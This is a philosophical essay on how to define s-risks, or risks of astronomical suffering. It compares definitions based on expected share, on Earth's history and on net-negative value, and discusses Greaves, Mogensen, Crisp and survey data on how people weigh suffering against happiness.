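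A percentage would not be enough, because shares depend on how people divide up the possibilities. C might be a tyranny that lasts for billions of years. If someone listed a hundred equally probable tyrants separately, each would account for less than 1 per cent of the expected suffering, and perhaps none would be an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor make the related point that each route to astronomical suffering may be improbable, but there are many routes, so the chance that at least one leads there may be fairly high. With a thousand independent routes, each with a probability of one in 10,000, that chance is almost 10 per cent.

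It is sensible to group possible outcomes by common cause, so that one event covers all the outcomes that the same measures could prevent. For example, a hundred possible tyrannies count as one event if the same political institutions would stop all of them. DiGiovanni argues that people should expect to find single events responsible for cosmically significant amounts of suffering only if a small set of factors causes a large fraction of expected suffering. DiGiovanni compares this to mental illness, where someone who finds no root cause behind most cases may have to choose among treatments for many separate conditions. A future could therefore be full of suffering from thousands of unrelated sources and contain no s-risk under the expected-share definition, because no single source accounts for a significant share of expected suffering.

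DiGiovanni considers it plausible that a single past event, the rise of factory farming, caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. That is hard to believe if wild fish and insects count for much, since they vastly outnumber farmed animals. The claim is easier to defend if the benchmark is action-relevant suffering, meaning suffering that people could have affected. Somebody in 1960 could have opposed the new farms but could have done very little for most wild animals.

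### Ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one

The article by Althaus and Gloor still includes the example that troubled the fund's reader. It still calls the example an s-risk but not an existential risk, except perhaps in the weak sense that the future would be even better if the 10^25 unhappy beings were happy too. The example predates the new wording and doesn't include an estimate of total expected suffering, which the new wording requires.

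Suppose the event is certain to happen, which maximises its expected suffering, and that all miserable beings suffer equally. Suppose also that in another possible future, one in every hundred of the 10^35 beings is miserable, which makes 10^33 victims. If that future has a probability of one in 100 million, it adds 10^25 expected victims, the same number as the event. If its probability is one in a million, it adds 100 times as many, and the event makes up only about 1 per cent of the total. So the event is significant only if people can be almost certain that nothing like the worse future will happen.

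Althaus and Gloor reject even the million-to-one forecast of happiness to suffering because they see too many unknowns to justify such an extreme ratio. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a future with 10^35 happy beings, or 10^34 in expectation. Even at a million to one, the expected suffering would equal that of 10^28 unhappy beings, and the suffering from the event in their example would be a thousandth of that. With a less optimistic ratio, the fraction would be smaller still. By their own estimates, their example probably fails the definition that the same article now gives.

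The fund manager who replied in 2018 came close to saying so, doubting that futures with ten billion times more happy people than unhappy ones account for much of what suffering-focused people most want to avoid. Another reader in the Effective Altruism Foundation discussion still thought that 10^25 unhappy individuals sounded like an s-risk, even in a universe that was good overall. The manager answered mostly on practical grounds. If a small part of an otherwise utopian population suffers because of some problem, almost everyone has reason to want a targeted solution, but very few would want to prevent the whole future to get rid of the problem. People can agree on this whether or not they call the problem an s-risk.

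The same event would probably be an s-risk under the Earth-history definition unless insects counted as well, because it would have about 2,000 victims for every animal in the count that included wild vertebrates. The 10^35 happy beings don't offset the 10^25 unhappy ones under either definition. The event falls below the new definition's threshold because people should expect more suffering from other sources. It would still fall below if the other 10^35 beings felt nothing, as long as the forecasts of suffering stayed the same.

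## Third view: suffering that outweighs everything good in the future

Only the net-negative definition, which the researcher who answered Leighton's forum question favoured, takes happiness into account. Under this definition, astronomical suffering is an s-risk only if it outweighs everything good in the future. Althaus and Gloor's example has 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, so the suffering would not outweigh the happiness at any ordinary exchange rate between the two. If the 10^35 beings felt nothing, there would be no happiness to offset the suffering, and the example would count as an s-risk.

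### A future worse than none

Some people think that a person can meet a fate worse than death. Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilisation can likewise meet a fate worse than extinction, for example if it survives but most people suffer enormously for most of their lives. A future in which suffering outweighs the good has negative value, whereas earlier writers on advanced AI had mostly worried about futures with no value, either because everyone is dead or because an AI with worthless values controls everything.

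Whether the future would hold more bad than good matters to anyone deciding whether to prevent extinction. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes the view that preventing extinction is especially important because so many flourishing lives could follow. If the lives that followed held more bad than good, the same reasoning would count against preventing extinction. Comparing future suffering with suffering in Earth's past, or with other expected suffering, doesn't show whether the bad would outweigh the good.

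Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom noted an exception, which is that if there were a big risk of "some hell scenario", it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make hell less likely. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, extinction 0 and hell minus 1,000. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of hell has an expected value of 68. A policy with a 13 per cent chance of extinction and no chance of hell has an expected value of 87. Someone following Maxipok would choose the first policy despite its lower expected value, because its total risk of existential catastrophe is 12 per cent instead of 13.

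Daniel's talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk made a similar contrast with extinction. Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks in its title, because they threaten all sentient life in the universe, not only humans and their successors, and because they add bad things as well as removing good ones. The net-negative definition guarantees that an s-risk would be worse than extinction, but Daniel's definition did not, as the Center's later example of a universe one quarter full of suffering shows. If each quarter of that universe holds the same amount of feeling, the whole is worse than nothing only if suffering counts more than three times as much as an equal amount of happiness.

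This view also answers the reader who objected that an s-risk sounded like "a pretty amazing outcome", because a future that is good on balance would not count as an s-risk.

The definition applies to each possible future separately, so an s-risk can exist even if the future is good on average. In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering overall if the two are weighted about equally. But they think the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a future worth minus 10 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 100. The expected value is 34, but the future will probably be net negative.

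### Three types of suffering outcome

Sotala and Gloor use the Earth-history definition for s-risks in general but also divide bad outcomes into three types, two of which concern the balance between good and bad lives. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population experiences hellish suffering at some point in time, enough to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", more people at some point in time have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", miserable lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

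One future can belong to several types, or to only one:

| Future | Astronomical | Net | Pan-generational net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 people in torment among 10^35 happy people | Yes | No | No |
| 6 billion miserable and 4 billion happy people for a century, then 10^20 happy lives | No | Yes | No |
| 10,000 survivors of a disaster, 9,000 of them miserable, who have no children | No | Yes | Yes |
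| 10^30 people in torment and 10^29 happy people in every generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the pan-generational type concerns the whole future. The other two only have to occur "at some point in time", so a civilisation could go through either and still have a very good history overall. Sotala and Gloor think classical utilitarians might accept either if it allowed more happy lives, but would avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances.

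The forum researcher's definition comes closest to a combination of the astronomical and pan-generational types. The 10,000 survivors have a future in which the bad outweighs the good, but their suffering is nowhere near astronomical, so only the last row of the table clearly describes an s-risk.

Counting happy and unhappy lives can give a different result from weighing happiness against suffering. Sotala and Gloor use what they call a simplified calculus, which scores a predominantly happy life +1, a predominantly unhappy life −1 and never existing 0, regardless of intensity. Suppose that in a population of ten, six people have lives slightly worse than nothing, at −1 each, and four have superb lives, at 50 each. Most lives are unhappy, but the total is 194. If six people instead have mildly pleasant lives, at 5 each, and four endure torture, at −100 each, most lives are happy, but the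 total is −370. A classical utilitarian who adds up well-being would welcome the first population, despite what Sotala and Gloor write about utilitarians, and would think the second worse than nobody existing at all.

A count of lives also ignores how long they last. Suppose 100 happy people live for a century, alongside ten miserable beings who each live for a year before others replace them. Happy people outnumber miserable ones ten to one at every moment. Over the century, though, there are 1,000 miserable lives and only 100 happy ones, so this is a pan-generational net suffering outcome even though it is never a net suffering outcome at any given moment. The error could be large in a future with many short-lived animals or digital minds. The net-negative definition avoids it by comparing amounts of suffering and happiness, but it requires a way to measure them.

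### Hyperexistential risk

Some writers have a separate name for outcomes worse than extinction. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) describes a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death". The article is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds can do, and applies the term to any AGI that would do something worse than quickly kill everyone and turn the universe into paperclips.

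This definition does not mention suffering. Someone who thinks permanent slavery is worse than death, even for slaves kept content with drugs, could call it a hyperexistential risk, but it would not be an s-risk. The definition also sets no minimum scale. If an AGI kept only 10,000 people alive and tortured them, the outcome could be worse than a quick death for everyone, but it would involve far less suffering than Earth has already seen.

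*Hellish existential catastrophe*, by Pablo, Gertler and Leo, uses "hyperexistential catastrophe" as another name for a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also "creates negative value on an astronomical scale". That adds the missing scale, but "negative value" can still come from something other than suffering. The definition also leaves unclear whether the negative value has to exceed the good that remains. Suppose a catastrophe ruined most of humanity's prospects, created 10^25 miserable beings and left 10^26 beings as happy as the others were miserable. It would create a great deal of negative value, but the future would still be worth having at an exchange rate of one unit of happiness to one unit of suffering.

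### Equal disasters on different sides of the bar

The net-negative definition can be written as a formula. Let H be the happiness and other good things in a future, S the suffering, and w the exchange rate, in units of happiness per unit of suffering. The value of the future is

V = H − wS

and an s-risk is a risk of a future in which S is astronomical and V is below zero. V is below zero whenever H divided by S is less than w. Althaus and Gloor's ticket buyers had to make the same comparison.

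Philosophers disagree about what determines w, but we will set it at 1 for now and assume that even a few units of suffering are astronomical. The future starts with 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, and then two identical disasters occur.

| | H | S | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disasters | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After one disaster adds 30 units of suffering | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After another adds 30 more | 100 | 120 | −20 |

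The two disasters hurt the same number of beings equally badly, and each reduces the value of the future by 30. Only the later one counts as an s-risk on this view, because it takes that value below zero. If they happened in the opposite order, the other disaster would be the s-risk.

The classification is even stranger before either disaster has happened. Either one alone would leave the future worth 10, so neither is an s-risk, though the two together are. Someone who checked a long list of dangers one at a time could find no s-risks, even if the dangers together would make the future far worse than nothing.

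A future can also become net negative without any extra suffering. If the painless deaths of happy beings removed half the happiness in the original future, H would fall to 50, S would stay at 60 and V would drop from 40 to −10. It would be odd to call these deaths a suffering catastrophe, so the definition must also require that the event cause the suffering that tips the balance.

### From whole futures to single events

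The formula classifies futures, whereas people who work on reducing risks usually think about events, such as a war or the rise of a tyrant. Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe offers a way to connect the two. In its preferred version, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value, measured relative to a baseline of immediate, painless human extinction.

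Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity painlessly dies out at once. Leaving permanence aside, C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable, since the concept is itself vague.

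Painless extinction is a loss of exactly 100 per cent on this scale, so an event that causes a larger loss leaves the future worse than extinction. Greaves does not define s-risks, but setting α to 100 per cent and requiring that astronomical suffering cause the loss gives a net-negative definition for events.

In the example, suppose that extinction is worth zero and that the future will certainly be worth 40 unless disaster strikes. One disaster reduces its value to 10, a loss of 75 per cent. That is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent. Both disasters together cause a loss of 150 per cent, which is worse than extinction. For people who have already lived through one disaster, the other is a loss of 300 per cent, because it reduces the future's value from 10 to −20. The closer the future's value is to zero, the smaller the loss needed to make it worse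 than extinction.

Greaves's definition also distinguishes causing a catastrophe from discovering one. In one of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly makes its rule permanent, while everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If people later learn the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery has not made the dictatorship permanent. To avoid counting the discovery as a catastrophe, Greaves uses counterfactual imaging, which evaluates an event by what would follow if it happened, not by what its occurrence would reveal. The same distinction is necessary for s-risks. If astronomers found that runaway machines had been filling a distant galaxy with tormented minds, the suffering catastrophe would be the launch of the machines, not its discovery.

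The definition's requirement that the loss of value be permanent suits s-risks less well. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, more than the total number expected after 2200, all of whom endure unrelieved torture. Then the sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants and life returns to normal. Greaves requires permanence partly to exclude such cases, which are unrealistic and would distract from the dangers that worry people in practice. But a definition of s-risks should include this kind of event, so an s-risk version should leave out the requirement.

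The case also shows that the value of "the future" depends on when people measure it. The sadist's future is net negative from today onward, so painless extinction now would be better. But all the torture is over by 2200 and the rest of the future is good, so extinction at that point would be a further disaster.

### If the future is already negative

Greaves warns that using extinction as a benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. The benchmark fails if, for example, w is 2. The original future, with 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, is then worth −20 before any disaster, so painless extinction would be an improvement of 20.

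With α at 90 per cent, the right-hand side of the formula is −18, so any event that causes a loss greater than −18 counts as an existential catastrophe. An event that doesn't change the future's value counts, because its loss is zero. A reform that improves the future from −20 to −5 also counts, because its loss is −15. An event is excluded only if it raises the future's value to −2 or more.

Raising α to 100 per cent doesn't help. An event would then count as an s-risk if the future would be worse than extinction should it happen, and someone who already expects a net-negative future would think this true of almost every event, even a sneeze. People who give suffering a lot of weight are the most likely to expect such a future, and they are also the most interested in s-risks. The term would be useless to them if it didn't distinguish trivial events from suffering on a galactic scale.

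A better test would measure how much worse the event makes the future, and compare that loss with something other than the value of the whole future. Greaves sketches such a comparison for people who think extinction would not be bad because humans do so much harm to animals. They could compare the loss with the intrinsic value of human lives alone. Suppose the human lives in a future are worth 50 and everything else is worth −70, for a total of −20. An event that made the future worse by 60 units would count as a catastrophe on the scale of losing all those human lives, while one that made it worse by 30 would not. This test works whether the future's total value is positive or negative, but only because it no longer uses zero as the threshold.

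### Negative, or worse than extinction

The forum researcher took a future of negative value to be worse than human extinction. On some scales this is true by definition. *No Easy Eutopia*, a paper from Forethought, which researches how to make the long-run future go well, gives guaranteed extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Any future with a negative value on this scale is therefore worse than extinction.

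But the formula H − wS adds up good and bad, and the total for a world without humans need not be zero, because wild animals could go on suffering long after people are gone. Suppose their suffering would make such a world worth −50, and people would relieve enough of it to make a future with humans worth −20. The human future would then be negative but 30 units better than extinction. Conversely, if animals left to themselves would be happy overall, with lives worth 20, a human future worth 10 would be positive but worse than extinction. Greaves reports that some writers think humans harm other species so much that early human extinction would be good on balance, even for a total utilitarian.

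Greaves avoids the problem by defining the value of humanity's future as the value that would disappear if humanity painlessly died out now. This leaves out anything that would happen either way, such as the pleasures of aliens who never meet anyone from Earth. Another Forethought paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), similarly uses the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the universe.

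Comparing a future with extinction is the right way to decide whether to prevent extinction, but it is less suitable for deciding what counts as an s-risk. Suppose that humanity's disappearance would leave an astronomical number of animals to suffer for billions of years, when people could have helped them. Extinction would be an s-risk if the test is whether the total value of the future is negative. But if the test is whether the future is worse than painless extinction, painless extinction could never be an s-risk, however many animals suffered afterwards. The words "painless" and "quickly" also matter, because a slow and agonising extinction would add more suffering.

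A future can have negative total value without containing any suffering. *No Easy Eutopia* describes critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its well-being is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it falls short. If the critical level is 10 and the future holds 10^20 short but pleasant lives worth 4 each, its value is −6 × 10^20. Someone who holds such a view might prefer extinction to this future, even though nobody in it suffers. An s-risk has to involve suffering that outweighs the good, so a negative total is not enough to establish one.

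### Misery in a rich future

If enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, a future can contain any amount of suffering without being an s-risk, as long as it contains enough happiness. For example, assume that all miserable lives are equally bad and that each happy life offsets exactly one of them. A future with 10^25 miserable beings and nobody else is then net negative. A future with 10^30 miserable beings and 10^31 happy ones is not, even though it has 100,000 times as many miserable beings.

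The forum researcher's advice to treat cases just above and just below the bar alike doesn't help here, because the richer future is far from the bar: its good exceeds its bad by 9 × 10^30 lives. Yet by the definition's arithmetic, sparing all its victims would do 100,000 times as much good as sparing everyone in the poorer future. It makes sense to prefer the richer future to extinction, but not to give its misery the milder label of "catastrophic suffering risk". Knutsson's argument that victims gain nothing from the happiness of others makes that label even harder to accept.

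The fund manager's point about targeted solutions is a good reason to distinguish the two futures, since the poorer one contains nothing worth keeping. But that point is about which remedies are acceptable, and people looking for the largest preventable suffering would still start with the richer future.

On some theories of value, the good in a future can offset only a limited amount of suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the idea that goodness has an upper bound. On this view, a society of 100 billion free and wonderfully happy people might already be close to the best possible, so more happy people would add very little. The paper argues that badness has no such limit. Its example is a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Making that future ten times larger seems to make it many times worse.

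The objection about hidden misery is much weaker on such a view. If goodness could never exceed 100 units, any future whose suffering counted for more than 100 would be net negative, no matter how many happy beings it held. The richer future above would almost certainly be an s-risk, since the suffering in 10^30 miserable lives would far outweigh goodness capped near the value of 100 billion happy people.

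But the limit makes it much harder for the future to have positive expected value. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that people could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a happy society in a single system is already close to the upper bound, and someone could fill every system with suffering, the worst outcome would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Even a one in 10^22 chance of that outcome would make the expected value of human survival negative. People who adopt a bounded view to keep happiness from offsetting misery are then left with the benchmark that doesn't distinguish trivial harms from catastrophes.

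### Survival and cooperation

Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that reducing the risk of human extinction could do good even if we expect a net-negative future. That expectation might seem to be a reason to welcome extinction, or at least not to prevent it. But the dangers that could kill everyone could also cause global catastrophes that leave survivors, and Rozendal expects those catastrophes to make the long-term future worse.

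Suppose the future is worth −20 without a pandemic, extinction is worth 0, and a pandemic would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If any survivors would build a harsher civilisation worth −30, the expected value after a pandemic is −27, so preventing the pandemic improves the expected value by 7. The result depends on how much harsher that civilisation would be. If it were worth −21, the expected value after a pandemic would be −18.9, slightly better than the −20 without one.

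Althaus and Gloor reach a similar practical conclusion without relying on such forecasts. They urge people who want to reduce s-risks to cooperate closely with people who work to prevent extinction. One of their reasons is moral uncertainty. Even those who care most about suffering may be wrong about values, so they have reason to welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open. Althaus and Gloor also think that both groups will achieve more by working together, since otherwise people who care about neither goal may control the future.

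## How suffering is weighed against happiness

A future could contain 10^33 happy lives and 10^30 miserable ones, a ratio of a thousand to one. The miserable lives would still outnumber all past lives on Earth, including those of insects, by about 250 to one, so the risk of this future is an s-risk under most readings of the Earth-history definition. To apply the net-negative definition, someone must first decide how much happiness it takes to make up for the suffering.

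### One future on five views

Classical utilitarians give equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight. If a future contains 10^33 happy lives and 10^30 miserable ones, and each happy life is as good as each miserable life is bad, the miserable lives cancel out 10^30 of the happy ones and leave 9.99 × 10^32. On this view, the future is very good overall and does not come close to counting as an s-risk.

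That result assumes that happiness and misery are equally intense. If the miserable lives consist of torture and the happy ones are merely pleasant, a classical utilitarian might think that a miserable life contains 10,000 times as much suffering as a happy life contains happiness. The future's total value would then be far below zero, even if a unit of suffering counts no more than a unit of happiness. People who disagree about such a future may disagree about how bad torture feels or about how much a given amount of suffering matters, and it is often hard to tell which.

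The higher the fixed exchange rate, meaning the amount of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering, the lower the value of a future that contains both. A future with 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering is good overall at a rate of 100. Its value is zero at a rate of 1,000 and deeply negative at 10,000.

DiGiovanni has raised an objection that applies to every fixed rate. In one world, ten billion people have wonderful lives, worth 100 units each. In a second world, a trillion people experience only suffering, at −100 each, and everyone else has a life barely worth living, at 0.01. With a rate of one, the second world is better if it has slightly more than 10^16 of the barely good lives. With a rate of 100, it needs slightly more than 10^18. Philosophers call this result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Raising the rate increases the number of barely good lives needed,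 but a large enough number always makes the second world better, so people who find that unacceptable need a view without a fixed rate.

One such view is the asymmetry about creating lives, on which it is bad to add a miserable person to the world but neutral to add a happy one. If everyone in the imagined future has yet to be born, the 10^33 happy lives count for nothing and the future is worth minus 10^30, even if the number of happy lives were a million times larger. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) explain in *Population ethical intuitions* that one argument for the asymmetry starts from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A person born into misery may be worse off for having been born, but nobody misses out when a happy person is never created. Happiness still matters within a life because it helps determine whether that life is miserable overall,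 so a year of torture in an otherwise splendid life may not count against the future.

On lexical views, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering that is bad enough. The name comes from dictionary order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. If even one of the 10^30 miserable lives is bad enough, the future is net negative. Otherwise, an ordinary exchange rate between happiness and suffering may apply.

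Finally, some people think that nothing has positive value. Strict negative utilitarians, for example, rank outcomes only by how little suffering they contain. On this view, every future with any suffering is net negative, so the net-negative definition requires only that the suffering be astronomical. This makes it very similar to the Earth-history definition.

| View | The imagined future | Happy lives needed for each miserable one |
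|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Positive | More than 1 |
| Fixed rate of 100 | Positive | More than 100 |
| Fixed rate of 10,000 | Negative | More than 10,000 |
| The asymmetry | Negative | No number is enough |
| Lexical view | Negative if any life is bad enough | No number is enough for such a life |
| Nothing has positive value | Negative | No number is enough |

### Mogensen's argument

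Lexical views sound extreme, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives one from five premises that many people would accept. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and wants to find out what it costs to avoid it. The premises, in plain words, are these:

1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
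3. Separability: the ranking of two populations stays the same if the same extra people exist alongside both.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
5. Enough lives that are not worth living, even if each is only slightly bad, outweigh any number of good lives.

The fourth premise is the contrary of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In Tim Mulgan's version, ten billion long lives of excruciating agony are better than a vast enough number of lives that are almost worth living. Most people find this hard to believe. Mogensen expects many people to accept the fifth premise too, because denying it implies that some lives are so valuable that any number of people may have bad lives for their sake.

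The argument first reduces the number of tortured lives in the fourth premise, say ten billion, to one. Suppose one tortured life is no worse than a trillion slightly bad ones. By separability, adding another tortured life is no worse than adding another trillion slightly bad ones, so by transitivity two tortured lives are no worse than two trillion slightly bad ones. After enough repetitions, ten billion tortured lives are no worse than 10^22 slightly bad ones, which contradicts the fourth premise. Any other number in place of a trillion leads to the same contradiction. Given completeness, a single tortured life is therefore worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

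If 10^33 happy lives were added to the world, then by the fifth premise some number of slightly bad lives, perhaps 10^40, would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all 10^40 slightly bad lives, so it also outweighs the happy lives. The same reasoning works for any number of happy lives, so no number of them can make up for one tortured life. Mogensen calls this view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism.

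Some readers may think they already held this view. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one neglected child, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, and readers can believe that while still thinking the happiness outweighs the misery. Mogensen would no longer have the same reaction if the child lived in a far-off country and the city's happiness did not depend on the child's misery, but its citizens could end that misery only by ruining the city. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that a similar intuition persists even when nobody uses the victim to benefit others.

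The main problem with the conclusion is that it seems to favour extinction, since somebody in the future will almost certainly have a terrible life. Defenders can set the threshold for a terrible life so low that perhaps nobody will ever have one. They can also say that the view only ranks populations and doesn't determine what people should do, and that there may be other reasons to preserve humanity.

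Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and thinks giving up separability has a serious drawback, because the value of creating people would then depend on populations nobody can affect. As the philosopher Derek Parfit put it, research into ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

Rejecting completeness is more plausible, since there may be pairs of populations where neither is better and the two are not equally good. But the remaining premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of happy ones. Mogensen cites 10^28 as a conservative figure for the expected number of future people. If the number of tortured lives needed is ten billion, the expected number would be below that only if each person's chance of such a life were less than one in a billion billion.

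People can also reject the fourth premise by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as classical utilitarians already do. If they reject both the premise and that conclusion, they have to say that some population of tortured lives is neither better nor worse than a vast population of slightly bad ones. It follows that wiping out all sentient life would not be worse than letting it continue, if the future would contain enough tortured lives.

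One way to reject the fifth premise is to give each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. The total deep score decides which population is better, and the trivial score only breaks ties. An excellent life might score (1, 0) and a slightly bad one (0, −1). One excellent life and a trillion slightly bad ones then total (1, −10^12), which is better than no lives at all. If a tortured life scores (−50, 0), 51 excellent lives outweigh it. Southan's *Summary* of the paper observes that this reopens the possibility that happy lives can make up for tortured ones.

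Rejecting the fifth premise looks like the least bad way to avoid the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the fourth premise already thinks that a difference in quality between bad lives can outweigh any difference in number. It is a small step to say the same about an excellent life and a slightly bad one, and doing so means rejecting the fifth premise. The drawback is that no number of slightly miserable animals could then make a future net negative as long as it also contained a few excellent lives.

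### An hour of torture

Mogensen's threshold applies to whole lives. In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp considers a threshold for a single experience, an hour of torture by electric shock. He argues that it is as reasonable to think no amount of good could make up for that hour as to think some amount could. On the first view, the hour would count against the future even if the rest of the victim's life were wonderful.

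Crisp supports this with more familiar comparisons. Some people think that reading a Jane Austen novel is worth more than any number of glasses of lemonade on a hot day, or that a year of agony is worse than any number of years with a sore hangnail. If one good can outweigh any amount of another good, and the same is true of bads, perhaps a bad can outweigh any amount of good.

One objection is that if the hour of torture were split into 3,600 separate seconds and scattered across an immensely long and happy life, it would seem a mistake to choose death over that life to avoid an occasional terrible twinge. Crisp replies that torture also involves dread, humiliation and despair, which take time to develop, so isolated seconds do not contain everything that makes the hour so bad. This is a good reply, but it makes the special badness of torture depend partly on understanding what is happening.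 An animal or a simple digital mind that felt pain without dread might never reach the threshold, however many such minds a future contained.

Few of the people who debate this have been tortured, and those who have may not remember it well. Crisp quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered severe pain from a tumour and later remembered only that the pain had occurred. He suspects that torture victims are more likely than others to accept the threshold, but offers no data. A lexical view can support optimism as well as pessimism. Crisp allows that some experience could be so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering, though he finds this less plausible.

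Holden Karnofsky, who writes about effective altruism, has argued that enough good can outweigh anything. He reasons that people accept tiny risks of being kidnapped and tortured for modest benefits, and if that is reasonable, a large enough benefit should justify even the torture itself. Bergman replies, in a work with Pilz and colleagues, that he thinks people reason so poorly about tiny probabilities that their behaviour is only weak evidence of what is rational. He also objects that Karnofsky's main example is a small chance of an early death, which takes away something good instead of adding suffering.

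Bergman's reply weakens the argument from everyday risks but leaves lexical views with a serious problem. If people multiply badness by probability and no benefit can make up for torture, then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture outweighs a pleasant walk. Defenders could avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, but they would then have to explain why they still worry about s-risks, some of which are also very unlikely.

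### What people judge

Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern as evidence of lives worse than death. Between July 2015 and March 2016, the researchers interviewed 180 seriously ill people in Philadelphia, who rated conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Albert (2016) reports in *Worse than death?* that more than 60 per cent rated incontinence and similar forms of dependence as equal to or worse than death, but fewer than 15 per cent rated constant moderate pain that way. The patients apparently feared dependence more than moderate pain, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would weigh suffering against happiness.

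Rubin urged caution about patients' answers in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a blog post from CHIBE, a University of Pennsylvania research centre. Each question described a single impairment, which may have led patients to focus too much on that impairment. People also often adapt to conditions they once thought intolerable.

Circumstances also change the answers. *Does context matter?* reports that, when given no context, respondents rated 15.5 per cent of a set of health states as worse than death in Australia, 5.3 per cent in Ireland and 12.2 per cent in the UK. When the researchers added that the person had three months to live and limited support, the shares rose to 32.5, 14.7 and 24.6 per cent. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, interviewed 28 people in Ghana, some of whom preferred death partly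 to spare their families the expense. People may therefore call a condition worse than death for reasons other than how it feels. Even a perfect measure of when someone would rather die would not show how many happy lives make up for another person's misery.

Caviola and colleagues asked Americans how they weigh suffering against happiness in a series of online experiments. In one, 474 people considered a world of 1,000 inhabitants, or the course of a single life. The happy people in the world felt as if they were falling in love, and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said about 76 per cent of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. They gave almost the same answer for the share of time a person would have to be happy within their own life.

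A further 356 participants used a scale from −100 to +100, with happiness and suffering either mild or extreme. Another 278 considered mild happiness and suffering that the researchers described as exactly equal in intensity. These are the average answers for whole populations:

| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if falling in love | As if under torture | 76% | 3.1 |
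| Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness | Mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering of equal intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

The last row is the most useful because it comes closest to separating how much suffering matters from how intense people imagine it to be. Participants still gave suffering extra weight on average, but their most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of them required only 50 or 51 per cent. Many people apparently weigh happiness and suffering as classical utilitarians do.

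In the imagined future with a thousand happy lives for each miserable one, 99.9 per cent of people are happy, which is well above every average in the table. But averages of percentages hide extreme views. If half of a group required 50 per cent of people to be happy and the other half required 99 per cent, the average would be 74.5 per cent, or about three happy people per unhappy one, even though half the group required 99 to one.

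People also demand more happiness when they have to act. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a pilot study in which Caviola's team asked 172 people under what conditions they would press a button to create a new world. On average, they required about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues also describe an older pilot, with only 14 participants, in which pressing a button would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. All but one participant said no number of people receiving pleasure would be enough. Reluctance to harm someone may explain part of this difference, and the wording may explain some of the rest.

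Participants did not share the asymmetry about creating lives. When 157 people considered adding one person to a world of a million neutral people, they rated adding an extremely happy person about one point above the midpoint of a seven-point scale and adding an extremely unhappy person about one point below it. Another experiment, with 369 people, found the same symmetry whether the world started empty or held ten billion people. In the forum discussion *The psychology of population ethics*, a reader doubted that participants had thought only about the new person's own life, since people asked about a happy child may also think of the happy parents.

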